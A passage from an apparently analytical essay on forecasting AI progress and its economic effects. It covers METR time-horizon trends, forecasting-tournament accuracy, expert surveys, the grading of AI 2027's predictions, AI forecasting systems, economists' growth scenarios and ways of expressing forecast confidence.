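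Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's team had not expected AI R&D to accelerate substantially, and that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Mowshowitz thinks they should have expected the acceleration, since the AI companies had been talking about it for some time.

A change of pace soon matters more than anything else in the forecast. Suppose the time horizon doubles every four months for a year, which makes three doublings, and four more are needed to reach year-long tasks. If the pace then doubles, those four take 8 months, for a total of 20 months. If the pace halves, they take 32 months, for a total of 44. A forecaster can't tell from the trend alone which to expect.

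### From a test score to an effect in the world

Even a correct forecast of the time horizon applies only to METR's tasks. These tasks have clear instructions and can be scored by software, while most jobs involve other people and changing goals.

Kwa and colleagues scored many of their tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as novelty and limited resources. AI did worse on messier tasks than on clean ones of the same length, but improved on both at a similar rate. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) covered other activities, such as driving and using a computer. It found similar exponential trends at very different levels, though much of the data was weaker. But Epoch AI found that the recent acceleration was concentrated in programming and mathematics, where developers can train AI on answers that a computer can check. Progress in other abilities may not have sped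 up as much.

The gap is large when companies measure their own work. Naam uses figures from OpenAI and Google to estimate that AI succeeds 80% of the time on jobs lasting about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Horizons inferred from test scores are 33 and 41 times longer, respectively. Much of this difference could come from whose working time is used to measure a job's length. If a newcomer takes 5 to 18 times as long as someone who knows the code, adjusting for this would still leave OpenAI's figure about two to seven times shorter than the one inferred from test scores. Messier work might explain the remaining gap.

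If the trends had the same slope, the 33-fold gap would only delay the forecast by about 15 months, the time five doublings take at the fast rate. But Naam also finds that OpenAI's horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than METR's chart would predict if extended. Four months is a short period, and he had to adjust the figures for vague instructions and faulty tools. But if the slower growth continues, the delay will keep getting longer.

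Tests of whole pieces of work support the same conclusion. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six AI models on tasks that Epoch AI's staff do. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, not even the two that scored highest on Epoch's index of AI capabilities. If a model did meet that standard, firms would still have to decide to adopt it.

A forecaster who wants a date for the automated coder must therefore decide what horizon on METR's tasks would be enough to replace a company's programmers. Requiring 20,000 hours instead of 2,000 makes the date 10 months later at the fast rate and 23 months later at the slow one. Forecasting is harder for work that has no trend yet. In METR's November tests, AI models designed new evaluations of AI, and METR's staff judged none of them useful. A score of zero gives a forecaster no growth rate to extend,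 unlike a trend line that starts at 16 minutes.

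## How earlier forecasts of AI turned out

The 169 participants in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament forecast nearer events as well as extinction. They may never learn who was right about extinction, but by mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares those answers with the participants' predictions.

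### A gold medal at 2.3%

One question was when an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. AI systems performed at gold-medal level in July 2025. The superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance and the domain experts 8.6%.

| Forecaster | Probability | Brier score | Logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 2.3% | 0.95 | 3.77 |
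| Domain experts | 8.6% | 0.84 | 2.45 |
| Someone who always says 50% | 50% | 0.25 | 0.69 |

Lower scores are better, and both groups scored very badly. But one bad score is only weak evidence of poor forecasting, because when a well-calibrated forecaster gives events a 2.3% chance, about one in every 43 of them will happen.

The superforecasters also gave low probabilities to the actual results on three tests of language models, which covered mathematics, general knowledge and reading long texts. Their probabilities were 9.3%, 7.2% and 20.1%, compared with the experts' 21.4%, 25% and 43.5%. Across these tests and the olympiad, the superforecasters' average was 9.7% and the experts' was 24.6%.

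If the four results were independent, someone who had trusted the two groups equally on AI should now favour the experts by about 65 to 1. This figure comes from multiplying together the ratios of the probabilities the two groups gave to each result. But the same improvement in language models lay behind all four results, so together they may provide little more evidence than one. Any one result alone would favour the experts by between 2 and 4 to 1.

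The experts may also have been less wrong about AI because they were more optimistic about technology in general. They expected faster progress than the superforecasters in climate technology too, and their forecasts there were less accurate. The experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. The experts thought machines would be removing 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year from the air by then, and the superforecasters thought 0.32 million, but the true figure was 0.01 million.

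The olympiad forecasters considered a gold medal possible but gave it too low a probability. They were overconfident, as economists were when they made their ranges too narrow. Shackle's worry about outcomes that nobody has listed doesn't explain this error, because the gold medal was listed.

### Judgement against simple rules

Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. Both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, whose average score would have ranked at about the 3rd percentile of the tournament. So the participants had some relevant knowledge, or at least knew how to avoid bad mistakes.

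Individual participants failed to beat two mechanical rules that require no knowledge of the subject. One rule assumes that nothing will change, and the other extends the current trend. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy considerably. There was weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule, but it did not beat the trend rule.

This result looks bad for months of research and argument, but it arose partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen, or quantities that change slowly. A forecast of "no change" is hard to beat on such questions but useless for predicting a first gold medal. The result gives forecasters a reason to start from the trend and to justify any departure from it. They can still use probabilities, since those can be derived from a trend too.

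The organisers had hoped that short-run accuracy would show whose views about the distant future to trust, but the correlations between participants' accuracy and their estimates of long-run risks were all close to zero. The scores therefore don't yet help anyone choose between the worriers and the sceptics. A weak link could have gone undetected, because thirty-eight questions, several of them related, can only rank people roughly.

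More of the questions resolve in 2030. One asks whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. If he does, the superforecasters' logarithmic score will be 4.6 and the experts' 2.4, where lower is better. If he doesn't, the scores will be 0.01 and 0.09, a difference too small to change many people's minds about either group.

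### The expert panel

The tournament ended just before ChatGPT came out, which partly excuses its participants' errors. The standing panel whose median expert expects AGI in 2050 began later and is due to run for three years, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*.

The panel's record is short, but early signs suggest it is repeating the earlier mistake. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research...* (2026) says recent benchmark results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress. The panelists had already seen ChatGPT, and the olympiad result was public. If they had fully learned from the earlier mistake, they would have raised their forecasts enough that some turned out too high and others too low.

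According to Portfolio, the median expert on the panel also expects much less progress than the heads of the leading AI companies. The experts' underestimates don't show that the company heads are right, because the company heads could be overestimating progress.

### Two wordings, two dates

Every round of the AI Impacts survey has shown a wide gap between the dates for all *tasks* and those for all *occupations*. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) gives the results of the first three rounds, and Portfolio gives those of the fourth.

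| Survey | Even odds for all tasks | Even odds for all occupations | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 (published in 2026) | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

The gap between forecasts for tasks and forecasts for occupations has narrowed since 2022. Grace and colleagues point out that only the question about tasks included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Before forecasting when occupations would be automated, respondents had to consider truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and then think of a job that machines would be among the last to take over. Picturing such a job probably leads people to give a later date, but it may not explain a difference of half a century.

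Forecasts also depend on whether the question fixes the year or the probability. The researchers asked half the respondents how likely machines were to do every task by a given year, and asked the rest in what year the probability would reach a given level. Both sets of answers describe the same probability curve. In 2023, respondents given fixed years put a 50% chance 34 years away, while those given fixed probabilities put it 17 years away. The fixed years were usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead, which may have suggested that a long wait was normal.

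The survey also asked respondents how much of the distance to human-level performance their own field had covered since they joined it. Extending that rate of progress gave an indirect median estimate of 19 years. The same survey therefore supports waits of 17, 19, 34 and 93 years, the last for all occupations.

Katja Grace, who has led all four rounds of the survey, argues in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that people underestimate how robust its method is. The 2023 round sampled researchers carefully, and most groups had similar response rates. But good sampling only establishes how researchers answer, and Grace and her colleagues warn that expertise in AI research doesn't make the respondents experts in forecasting it.

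The Forecasting Research Institute has also had trouble with wording. Some of its questions ask panelists to predict what the panel will later decide. A panelist might expect 40% of her colleagues to call progress rapid and still think rapid progress very unlikely. The institute had to revise its first report because it had misdescribed the answers to one such question, according to comments under its announcement. Titotal then explained the error at length.

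### Dates that moved

Researchers' forecasts in surveys have not moved steadily in one direction. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2025) describes a poll from 2012 and 2013 in which experts gave high-level machine intelligence a 50% chance of arriving by about 2040 to 2050. AI Impacts put that date at 2061 in a survey three years later, and its estimate did not return to the earlier range until 2023. The polls asked different people, so the changes may not reflect anyone changing their mind.

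Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the forecast date for AI being able to do all tasks moved 13 years earlier, and the date for all occupations moved 48 years earlier. The dates for 32 narrower tasks, such as folding laundry, moved only one year earlier on average, and 11 of them moved later. Respondents expected AI to do most of these narrower tasks within a decade, so those dates had less room to move. But ChatGPT came out between the two surveys, and excitement about AI may have influenced the more distant forecasts.

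Judging a revised forecast requires allowing for the time that has passed. Suppose a forecaster thinks AGI has the same chance of arriving each year, and a 50% chance of arriving within 45 years. If it hasn't arrived after eight years, she should still give it a 50% chance of arriving within the next 45, so her date should move eight years later. By that reasoning, the date of 2061 given in 2016 should have become 2069 by 2024. The survey instead gave 2042, which is 27 years earlier.

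Metaculus forecasts for AGI have moved both earlier and later. Grace and colleagues report that the site's median fell from 2039 in 2023 to 2031 in 2025. By July 2026, Metaculus's list of questions showed October 2032 for the "first general AI system". If this is the same question, forecasters put AGI about six years away in both 2025 and 2026. A consistent forecaster would move the date back in this way after an uneventful year, though critics might say that the date recedes as one approaches it.

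A forecaster who expects to move her date earlier next year already has a reason to move it now, so repeated revisions in the same direction can be a sign of bias. The AI Impacts date for when AI could do all tasks has moved earlier in three surveys in a row. This is only weak evidence of bias, because three changes that are each equally likely to go either way will all go the same way a quarter of the time.

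### AI 2027 after a year

*AI 2027* is a month-by-month scenario published in April 2025, in which AI takes over all coding in early 2027 and becomes superintelligent by the end of that year. The AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario, graded it early in 2026 and concluded in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that progress on the things it could measure had gone at roughly 65% of the predicted pace.

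*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* converts this into dates by stretching the time since publication. The 21 months to the start of 2027 become about 32, and the 33 months to the end of that year become about 51, so the same transition would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. Before counting any help from AI, the authors expected it to take even longer, because they thought computing power and research staff would grow more slowly.

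The 65% figure depends on how the predictions are averaged. The authors grouped their predictions into categories and got between 58% and 66%. Counting every prediction separately gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, which they considered a worse guide. At 84%, the transition would run from about May 2027 to July 2028, ending about a year earlier than at 65%.

Some of the grades also rest on new judgements. The forecasters gave their prediction of how much AI would speed up research a grade of only 17%. One of them explained in a comment on the blog Second Thoughts that this was mainly because they had changed their estimate of how large the speed-up was, not because it had grown more slowly than expected. He added that AI companies' revenue was ahead of the scenario's forecast.

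Alarming forecasts can be too early, and these forecasters deserve credit for checking theirs. But by November 2026 they again expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. The pace had picked up since the 65% figure, which is hard to explain if that figure is treated as a permanent correction.

Two other records are harder to use because they lack probabilities. In 2021 Kokotajlo wrote *What 2026 Looks Like*, a year-by-year story about AI. In *Introducing AI 2027*, on Astral Codex Ten, Alexander says a reader could mistake it for a "somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history" of the four years that followed. But Alexander co-wrote *AI 2027* with Kokotajlo. People also remember the story partly because it turned out well.

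The annual State of AI Report ends with about ten predictions for the coming year, and its publishers grade them in the next edition. Of 69 predictions made from 2018 to 2025, they count 33 as right, 13 as partly right and 23 as wrong. The predictions were made without probabilities, so nobody can say whether being right 48% of the time is a good result. That depends on how likely the predicted events seemed at the time.

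### Whether the errors can be corrected

If experts consistently underestimate AI, their forecasts could still be useful, because readers who know about the error can correct for it. Experts underestimated AI in 2022 and seem to have done so again since, so there is a case for adjusting their benchmark forecasts upwards.

It is hard to decide how much to raise forecasts of AI progress. All four of the AI results that surprised the tournament's forecasters did happen, so the best correction fitted to those four alone would raise every such forecast to 100%. Finding a sensible size would also require examples of AI advances that forecasters expected but that didn't happen. A general rule doesn't provide the right correction either. Assuming that technology advances faster than forecast would have made the hydrogen forecasts less accurate, and assuming this only about AI would have done the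 same to the forecasts in *AI 2027*.

Corrections based on past errors work best when the same group is answering the same kind of question. If Lifland and colleagues' forecasts are now too fast by the same proportion as their scenario was in 2025, an event they expect at the end of 2027 would come in about August 2028. But they have seen the scenario's grades and may have already adjusted for them, in which case applying the 65% again would correct for the same error twice.

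Kay and King could object that these forecasters shouldn't be compared to a watch, because they never had a working method. This seems largely right for the distant survey dates. To correct the researchers' date for full automation, a reader would first have to choose between 2042 and 2098, and the survey answers give no reason to prefer either. The dates show little more than that researchers take seriously the possibility of full automation this century.

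On short-run questions, however, the tournament's participants clearly beat the public, and combining their answers improved accuracy further. They were badly wrong about AI, but they found out within three years, and only because they had put the chance of a gold medal at 2.3%. If they had just called it "unlikely", they could have defended the forecast by pointing out that unlikely things sometimes happen.

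### When the forecaster is an AI

Several companies now sell AI systems built to make forecasts. Most of these systems guide an ordinary language model through a long process of searching, reading and estimating. Alexander tried FutureSearch's system for *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), asking whether the rate of colds in the United States would halve by 2040. The system consulted 212 sources in five minutes, at a cost of $8, and estimated a 7% chance. Preseen's system gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave 5–10%. This agreement is encouraging, although forecasters who read the same articles can agree and all be wrong.

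Competitions are a better test of how well AI systems forecast. In the spring 2026 Metaculus Cup, which had about fifty questions on world events, humans came first and second and Preseen's system came third. Preseen's system also beat every human in a tournament on financial markets. Alexander puts the best AI systems at about 31 on a scale that Metaculus uses, and professional human forecasters at 36. The AI scores have been rising by 0.9 points a month, and at that rate they would match the professionals' in about six months. Metaculus forecasters gave a 15% chance that an AI would win the summer Cup and a 95% chance that one would win by 2030.

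Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will not do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting events such as elections. They think most of the remaining error comes from chance, and that people are already close to as accurate as forecasters can get. Daniel Reeves, who co-wrote a 2010 study of prediction markets, takes a similar view. In that study, markets on cinema takings and sport beat simple statistical models by only 3–6%.

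In Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?*, Alexander replies that sport is a poor guide because leagues use salary caps and drafts to keep matches close. In Reeves's data, the markets' Brier score was only 0.04 better than saying 50% every time. Professional forecasters beat that baseline by 0.13 on Metaculus questions, which are mostly about world politics. Alexander gives 70–30 odds that AI will become much better than the best humans at forecasting.

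He also estimates how far AI would surpass human forecasters, supposing that it improves on them as much as some earlier advance improved on what came before. The last column of the table gives the average probability that such an AI would assign to an event that will happen, when the forecast from a market of strong human forecasters is 50%.

| Earlier advance | AI's highest score | AI's probability |
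|---|---|---|
| From simple statistical models to prediction markets | 56 | 54% |
| From professional forecasters to Samotsvety | 65 | 56% |
| From the best human chess players to the best machines | 85 | 62% |

Alexander admits that this is rough arithmetic, done partly with AI's help, and the chess comparison is a stretch. But even under the most generous assumptions about these machines, most of the uncertainty would remain.

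Whether AI systems can forecast better than the Metaculus professionals will help show how much of the uncertainty is ignorance. Always answering 50% gives a Brier score of 0.25, where lower is better, and the professionals appear to average about 0.12. Part of that is error, and the rest is chance that no forecaster could remove. If AI systems scored 0.08 on the same questions, at least a third of the 0.12 must have been error. If they stop improving at 0.12, the remaining uncertainty may all be chance, or the systems may have picked up human limits from the writing they were trained on.

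Alexander thinks that whether AI will take most jobs by 2050 may involve almost no randomness, so someone who fully understood both AI and economics could nearly work out the answer. That seems too optimistic, because the answer also depends on laws that nobody has written yet, and lawmakers may write them in response to such forecasts.

He found it hard to defer to these systems himself. When he asked about a treaty between the United States and China to slow AI down, which he hopes for, FutureSearch gave it a 1% chance and Preseen 2.2%. He decided that the question was too unlike those the systems had proved themselves on. He may be right, since their record comes from forecasting elections, wars and markets a few months ahead, but he also noticed that he had rejected their forecasts the first time they seriously conflicted with his own view.

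## Forecasting what AI will do to the economy

To forecast whether AI will take most jobs by 2050, someone has to predict what AI will be able to do, and then how firms, workers and governments will respond. An economic forecast about AI is therefore two forecasts in one:

$$\text{expected growth} = \sum_i P(\text{AI reaches level } i) \times (\text{growth if it does})$$

Two people may both forecast 3% growth, one because they expect extremely capable AI that firms adopt slowly, and the other because they expect mediocre AI that firms adopt immediately.

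### What economists expect

In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) asked for the two parts separately. Between October 2025 and February 2026 they surveyed 69 economists, 52 people who work at AI companies or on AI policy, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the American public. The questions took eight hours on average, and the experts earned $100 an hour. Only about 3% of the experts they invited finished, and two of the 69 economists came from their list of famous economists.

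Participants considered three scenarios for 2030. In the slow one, AI can do half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person a day. In the moderate one, it can do almost all of those that take five days, and robotaxis can drive anywhere people can. In the rapid one, AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks and can compress years of research into months or days. An ability counts only if AI is as cheap and reliable as a person, but the scenarios don't specify whether anyone uses the AI.

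| Economists' answers | Slow | Moderate | Rapid | Overall forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average probability | 38.6% | 47.4% | 14.0% | – |
| Median annual growth, 2025–29 | 2.0% | 2.6% | 3.3% | 2.5% |
| Median annual growth, 2045–49 | 2.0% | 2.8% | 3.5% | 2.5% |
| Share of adults in the labour force, 2050 | 59.2% | 57.0% | 55.0% | 58.3% |

Weighting the three growth rates for 2025–29 by their probabilities gives 2.5%, the same as the overall forecast. This is only modestly higher than most official and private forecasts, which are close to 2%.

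One extra percentage point of growth a year would make the American economy 25% larger by 2050 in the rapid scenario than in the overall forecast. The economists also expect the richest tenth of households to own 80% of the country's wealth by then, up from 71% in 2023. Karger and colleagues compare the rapid scenario with the slow one and attribute about ten million lost jobs to AI.

The economists are less certain about growth in the rapid scenario. Their median 80% range for 2045–49 is 1.0% to 7.0%, compared with 0.4% to 5.0% overall. The AI experts expect faster growth, with a median of 5.3%, and at least a quarter of them expect 10% or more.

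### Disagreement about pace and about effects

The economist Tom Cunningham (2025) compared fourteen published forecasts in *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth*. He concluded that forecasters largely agree about what very capable AI would do to growth, but disagree about whether it is coming soon.

Karger and colleagues tested this on their survey. They combined the economists' probability distributions into one and split its variance, or spread, into four parts.

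| Source of the spread | Growth, 2030 | Growth, 2050 | Labour force, 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each economist's uncertainty about the outcome within a scenario | 78.7% | 75.3% | 56.7% |
| Disagreement between economists about the outcome within a scenario | 16.1% | 19.4% | 39.7% |
| Each economist's uncertainty about which scenario will happen | 4.9% | 5.0% | 3.5% |
| Disagreement between economists about which scenario will happen | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.2% |

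Economists' disagreement about AI's economic effects accounts for about fifty times as much of the spread in their forecasts of 2030 growth as their disagreement about the pace of AI progress. But most of the spread comes from each economist's own uncertainty about growth, which remains even when they are told how good AI becomes.

The method could have produced the opposite result. In a hypothetical example from Karger and colleagues, one forecaster gives the rapid scenario a 40% chance and expects 8% growth in it, while another gives it a 10% chance and expects 6% growth. Both expect growth of about 2% otherwise. Disagreement about pace accounts for 11% of the spread in this example, and disagreement about effects accounts for 3%.

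The real economists differ from this pair because they think rapid AI would add only about one point of growth. A quarter of them give the rapid scenario a probability of 6.7% or less, and a quarter give it 20% or more. That 13-point gap, multiplied by one point of growth, changes the forecast by only 0.13 points. Their growth forecasts within the rapid scenario vary much more, with the middle half ranging from 2.9% to 4.5%. If they all thought rapid AI meant 18% growth, the same 13-point gap would change the forecast by about two points.

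Some of the apparent disagreement about AI's economic effects is really disagreement about how AI will develop. The calculation combines the slow and moderate scenarios, so economists who disagree about which of the two is likelier are counted as disagreeing about effects. By a rough estimate from the survey's figures, this accounts for one or two percentage points of the 16.1%. Karger and colleagues acknowledge that two economists may also imagine different AI systems when they read the rapid scenario. The calculation also treats growth above 10% as if it were 10%, which understates the views of anyone who expects explosive growth.

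These problems probably don't account for a fiftyfold difference. The Forecasting Research Institute put some of the same questions to its standing panel in February 2026. The median economist on that panel gave the rapid scenario a 20% chance, double the median in the main survey, yet both groups expected 2.5% growth in 2030. The groups were made up of different people, so this isn't proof, but it suggests that economists could come to see the rapid scenario as much more likely without changing their growth forecasts.

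Cunningham could still be right about the forecasts he compared, because some assumed AI that does a twentieth of all work and others assumed AI that does all of it. Karger and colleagues asked everyone to assume the same AI capabilities and found that people still disagreed.

### From 0.07 points to an explosion

Daron Acemoglu, who won the Nobel Prize in economics in 2024, made the lowest of the well-known forecasts. As Cunningham summarises it, Acemoglu took an estimate that AI could help with 20% of tasks in the American economy, and another that firms could profitably automate 23% of those within ten years. That makes 4.6% of all tasks. He assumed a saving of 27% on labour, which makes up only part of a task's cost, so his result implies that the tasks become about 15% cheaper overall. The gain in productivity is the share of tasks multiplied by the saving:

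$$0.20 \times 0.23 \times 0.154 \approx 0.71\%$$

That is about 0.07 percentage points a year over ten years. The economists Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel used the same formula but read the evidence for each input differently, and got 0.68 points a year, nearly ten times as much.

A saving as modest as Acemoglu's would not lead to explosive growth even if AI did every task. A 15% saving would raise productivity by 15% once, or about 1.4% a year for a decade. Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, however, get growth of 18% a year from a model in which machines learn to do all work within twenty years.

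The difference is whether economic growth still requires people. A bakery that buys a second oven today also needs a second baker, so buying ovens alone soon stops being profitable. If machines can do the baker's job and also build more machines, the owner can keep reinvesting without running out of workers. Suppose $100 of these machines produces $40 of goods a year, the owners reinvest half of that, and 5% of the machines wear out each year. The stock of machines and their output then both grow by 15% a year. If machines also do the research that improves machines, growth can keep speeding up.

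A few tasks that only people can do would be enough to prevent explosive growth. Imagine a job with ten steps that each take an hour. If AI does nine of them instantly, a worker finishes ten times as many jobs, but output stops rising until someone automates the tenth step. A tenfold gain spread over fifty years is 4.7% a year, which is fast but not explosive. The forecasts therefore depend heavily on whether AI will do all work or only nearly all of it, and on whether people can find ways around the steps it can't do.

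In GATE, a model from Epoch AI, world output is growing by 30% a year by 2035 on the standard settings, and growth can pass 20% when AI does only 30% of tasks. But the model's results depend on vast investment. The ideal investment in AI for 2025 in the model is about $25 trillion, whereas five of the biggest American technology companies together invested about $448 billion that year. Ege Erdil, its lead author, says he doesn't expect 30% growth in the United States over the next ten years.

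Karger and colleagues report a more cautious forecast by Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, who put the chance of explosive growth by 2100 at roughly 50% if people develop AI that can broadly substitute for human labour. They are this uncertain because regulation, physical limits or a failure to control AI could prevent such growth. The overall chance is lower, because the forecast assumes that people develop such AI.

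### Whether past growth is a fair guide

Economists who expect modest growth mostly appeal to history. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* summarises the reasons they gave in the survey. Some cited the decades it took for electricity, cars and personal computers to raise productivity. Others pointed to ageing populations and the time it takes to build power stations. Several doubted double-digit growth because no developed economy has ever sustained it.

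The American growth record is a sound base rate for the overall forecast, which has to allow for AI that disappoints or spreads slowly. But using it for the rapid scenario comes close to assuming that growth will stay near past rates. Nearly all work needed people in every year of that record, and in the rapid scenario that is no longer true.

History can still help us estimate delays. Planning disputes, retraining and new laws take time however capable the AI is. Electricity took about thirty years to raise productivity, according to Aghion and Bunel. If AI that surpassed people in 2030 took as long, the effect would arrive around 2060, too late for the economists' forecasts for 2050 but well before Erdil and Besiroglu's deadline of 2100. The two sides may therefore disagree less than they appear to, because a long delay would postpone faster growth without ruling it out.

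People who expect explosive growth also choose which history to cite. They can point to the farming and industrial revolutions, which are only two cases, and to the East Asian economies whose growth peaked at around 12% a year. Those economies show that a society can build and reorganise at that speed, but they were adopting technology that others had already invented.

Participants saw charts of past growth beside each question, and Karger and colleagues accept that this may also have kept their forecasts too close to past growth. With so little relevant history, the economists should at least give wide ranges. In the rapid scenario, their upper figure is 7.0%, which leaves about a one in ten chance of faster growth. If their ranges are half as wide as they should be, like the worst of the professional forecasts that Del Negro tested, the upper figure should be 10.5%.

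### Investors flying blind

The columnist Clive Crook thinks nobody can give useful odds on whether the economy will crash or boom. In The Star's *Investors are flying blind into the ‘golden age’* (2025), he borrows King's idea of radical uncertainty. He argues that the United States has overturned its policies on trade, public borrowing and the central bank all at once, just as AI may be starting an economic revolution. He considers measures of risk based on past patterns nearly useless, because the data behind experts' models contain nothing like this. He says investors are betting on a golden age "without a clue what it means".

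Crook is right that a model fitted to past decades can't supply the odds of an AI boom, but he makes judgements of likelihood himself. He considers whether AI caused the fast output growth and rising unemployment in American figures, and decides that this "seems unlikely" because it is early days. An investor also acts on some view of the odds, whether she buys or waits, as the minister did when deciding whether to pay for retraining. If she works out what that view is, she can ask whether she believes it and how much she can afford to lose.

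Investors also seem to respond to uncertainty about AI. Juan Reyes, in *Why uncertainty about artificial intelligence matters for the economy*, built an index from news articles that mention AI, the economy and uncertainty together. After an unexpected rise of typical size in the index, American share prices fall by about 1.1% and stay lower for some time. Wages fall by nearly 0.2% while employment hardly changes, perhaps because workers bargain less hard when they fear that a machine could replace them. The evidence is tentative because the effects are small and the margins of error are wide, but it suggests that uncertainty about AI can affect the economy before AI itself does.

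Investors could also make the opposite mistake of taking the survey as reassurance. Morningstar's *AI Isn’t the Boom, or the Bust, Many Expect* describes the survey as "a surprisingly coherent consensus". The economists' median forecasts agree closely, but investors also need to know about the wide ranges around them.

### What early data could show

AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* recommends checking which model's assumptions hold in the real economy instead of guessing about the future. That is good advice, because growth data can take many years to reveal AI's effect. Suppose annual growth varies by about two points around its average for reasons unrelated to AI. An economist would then need about 17 years of data to have an even chance of detecting a rise from 2.5% to 3.3% by the usual statistical standard. Detecting Acemoglu's 0.07-point rise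 would take more than 2,000 years. Growth of 18% would be obvious in the first year, but by then it would be too late to prepare.

The amount of work people do with AI is a quicker test of how fast it spreads. The economists surveyed estimate that generative AI will assist 8% of working hours by 2030 in the slow scenario and 24% in the rapid one, up from about 3% in 2024. If AI reaches the rapid scenario's abilities and the share is still below 10%, the economists who stress delays will have been right. Acemoglu's forecast will have been too low if firms have profitably automated far more than 4.6% of tasks before 2034, or are saving much more than 27% on labour.

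Data on jobs are harder to interpret. Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the American jobs most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% relative to other workers, and in August 2026 they put the gap at 19%. But Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard found a similar decline in Denmark that was not strongly linked to whether a firm had adopted AI, so something other than AI may have caused part of the decline. Comparing firms that adopt AI with similar firms that don't is a better test than comparing occupations.

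Wages could help show whether people are still the bottleneck. If AI does nine steps of a job and only people can do the tenth, those people become more valuable. In Korinek and Suh's model, wages fall by about 85% once machines can do nearly everything, but only after automation passes a threshold, so rising wages today don't rule out a later fall. An earlier warning would be a drop in pay for the work that AI still can't do, as displaced workers crowd into it.

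Investment is the other indicator to watch, since explosive growth requires owners to keep turning output into more machines. In GATE, spending on computing power may exceed 10% of world output. If AI can do most work and investment stays far below that, the model's assumptions about how people respond are wrong, even if its assumptions about the technology are right.

The growth forecasts for the rapid scenario can be scored only if that scenario happens, and the economists give it a 14% chance. If AI progress is slow or moderate, growth near 2.5% will fit nearly every model, so it won't show who was right about the effects of AI that surpasses people.

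## How forecasters should state their confidence

A government that reads "12% by 2030" can't tell whether the forecaster spent a year on the question or ten seconds. It also can't tell whether next month's news is likely to change the forecast. Forecasters can give this information in several ways, some of which leave out the percentage.

Suppose a forecaster called Helen gives AGI a 12% chance of arriving by the end of 2030 and a 50% chance of arriving by 2040. She could report this belief in any of the following forms.

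| Form | What Helen would write |
|---|---|
| Single date | AGI in 2040 |
| Spread over years | Even odds by 2040, and an 80% chance that it arrives between 2030 and 2100 |
| Probability with a note on the evidence | 12% by the end of 2030, but the evidence is thin and informed people disagree widely |
| Probability with its likely movement | 12% by the end of 2030, and I expect to move by about 9 points within a year |
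| Range of probabilities | Between 3% and 30% by the end of 2030 |
| Separate words for likelihood and confidence | Unlikely by the end of 2030 (low confidence) |
| Claim about her model | I see few plausible ways for AGI to arrive by the end of 2030 |
| Scenarios | AGI arrives by 2030 in one future and much later in another, so plan for both |

### A date or a spread

The single date leaves out the most information, including that Helen sees a 12% chance of AGI within about four years and a 10% chance that it won't come this century.

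In an essay for Forethought, Toby Ord criticises forecasts that give a single date, and his main example is Kokotajlo's median of 2030 for AGI. He thinks a smart policymaker who saw the whole forecast would take it to mean that AGI could come anywhere from next year to six presidential terms from now, with a one in five chance that it falls outside that range. Someone who heard only the median, "four years", would expect AGI in three to five.

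Ord also divides Kokotajlo's forecast by American presidential term, giving a 28% chance for the current term, 35% for the next, 13% for the one after and 24% for all later ones. A planner who prepared only for the most likely term would have a 65% chance of preparing for the wrong one.

People also treat a named year as a deadline and complain once it passes, although an event has an even chance of coming later than its median date. Ord expects *AI 2027* to draw such complaints in 2027. The year was meant as an illustration, but many news outlets reported it as a sharp prediction.

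Ord thinks forecasters should spread their probability over a wide range of dates because well-informed people still disagree. In 2023 Kokotajlo, Cotra and Erdil each forecast when AI would be able to replace 99% of fully remote jobs. Their medians were far apart, but their probability distributions overlapped considerably, and Ord considers combining the three a reasonable approach. The result still depends on whose forecasts one chooses to combine, and adding someone who expects AGI next century would change it.

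A spread lets people work out what the uncertainty means for their own plans. Ord estimates that a book needs about five years to have an effect, and that transformative AI has about a one in five chance of arriving sooner. The book therefore keeps about 80% of the value he would otherwise expect from it. A writer who knew only a single date might ignore the risk if it were Ord's median of 2038, or never start the book if it were Kokotajlo's 2030.

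A wide spread can also give people an excuse. Ord worries that ministers will pick whichever credible date they like best. He compares them to a mayor who hears that a nearby volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year, and carries on as normal because the experts also find it credible that it won't. Helen can make it harder for a minister to pick a convenient date by giving a probability for the period the minister has to plan for, such as 12% by the end of 2030.

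### How good the evidence is

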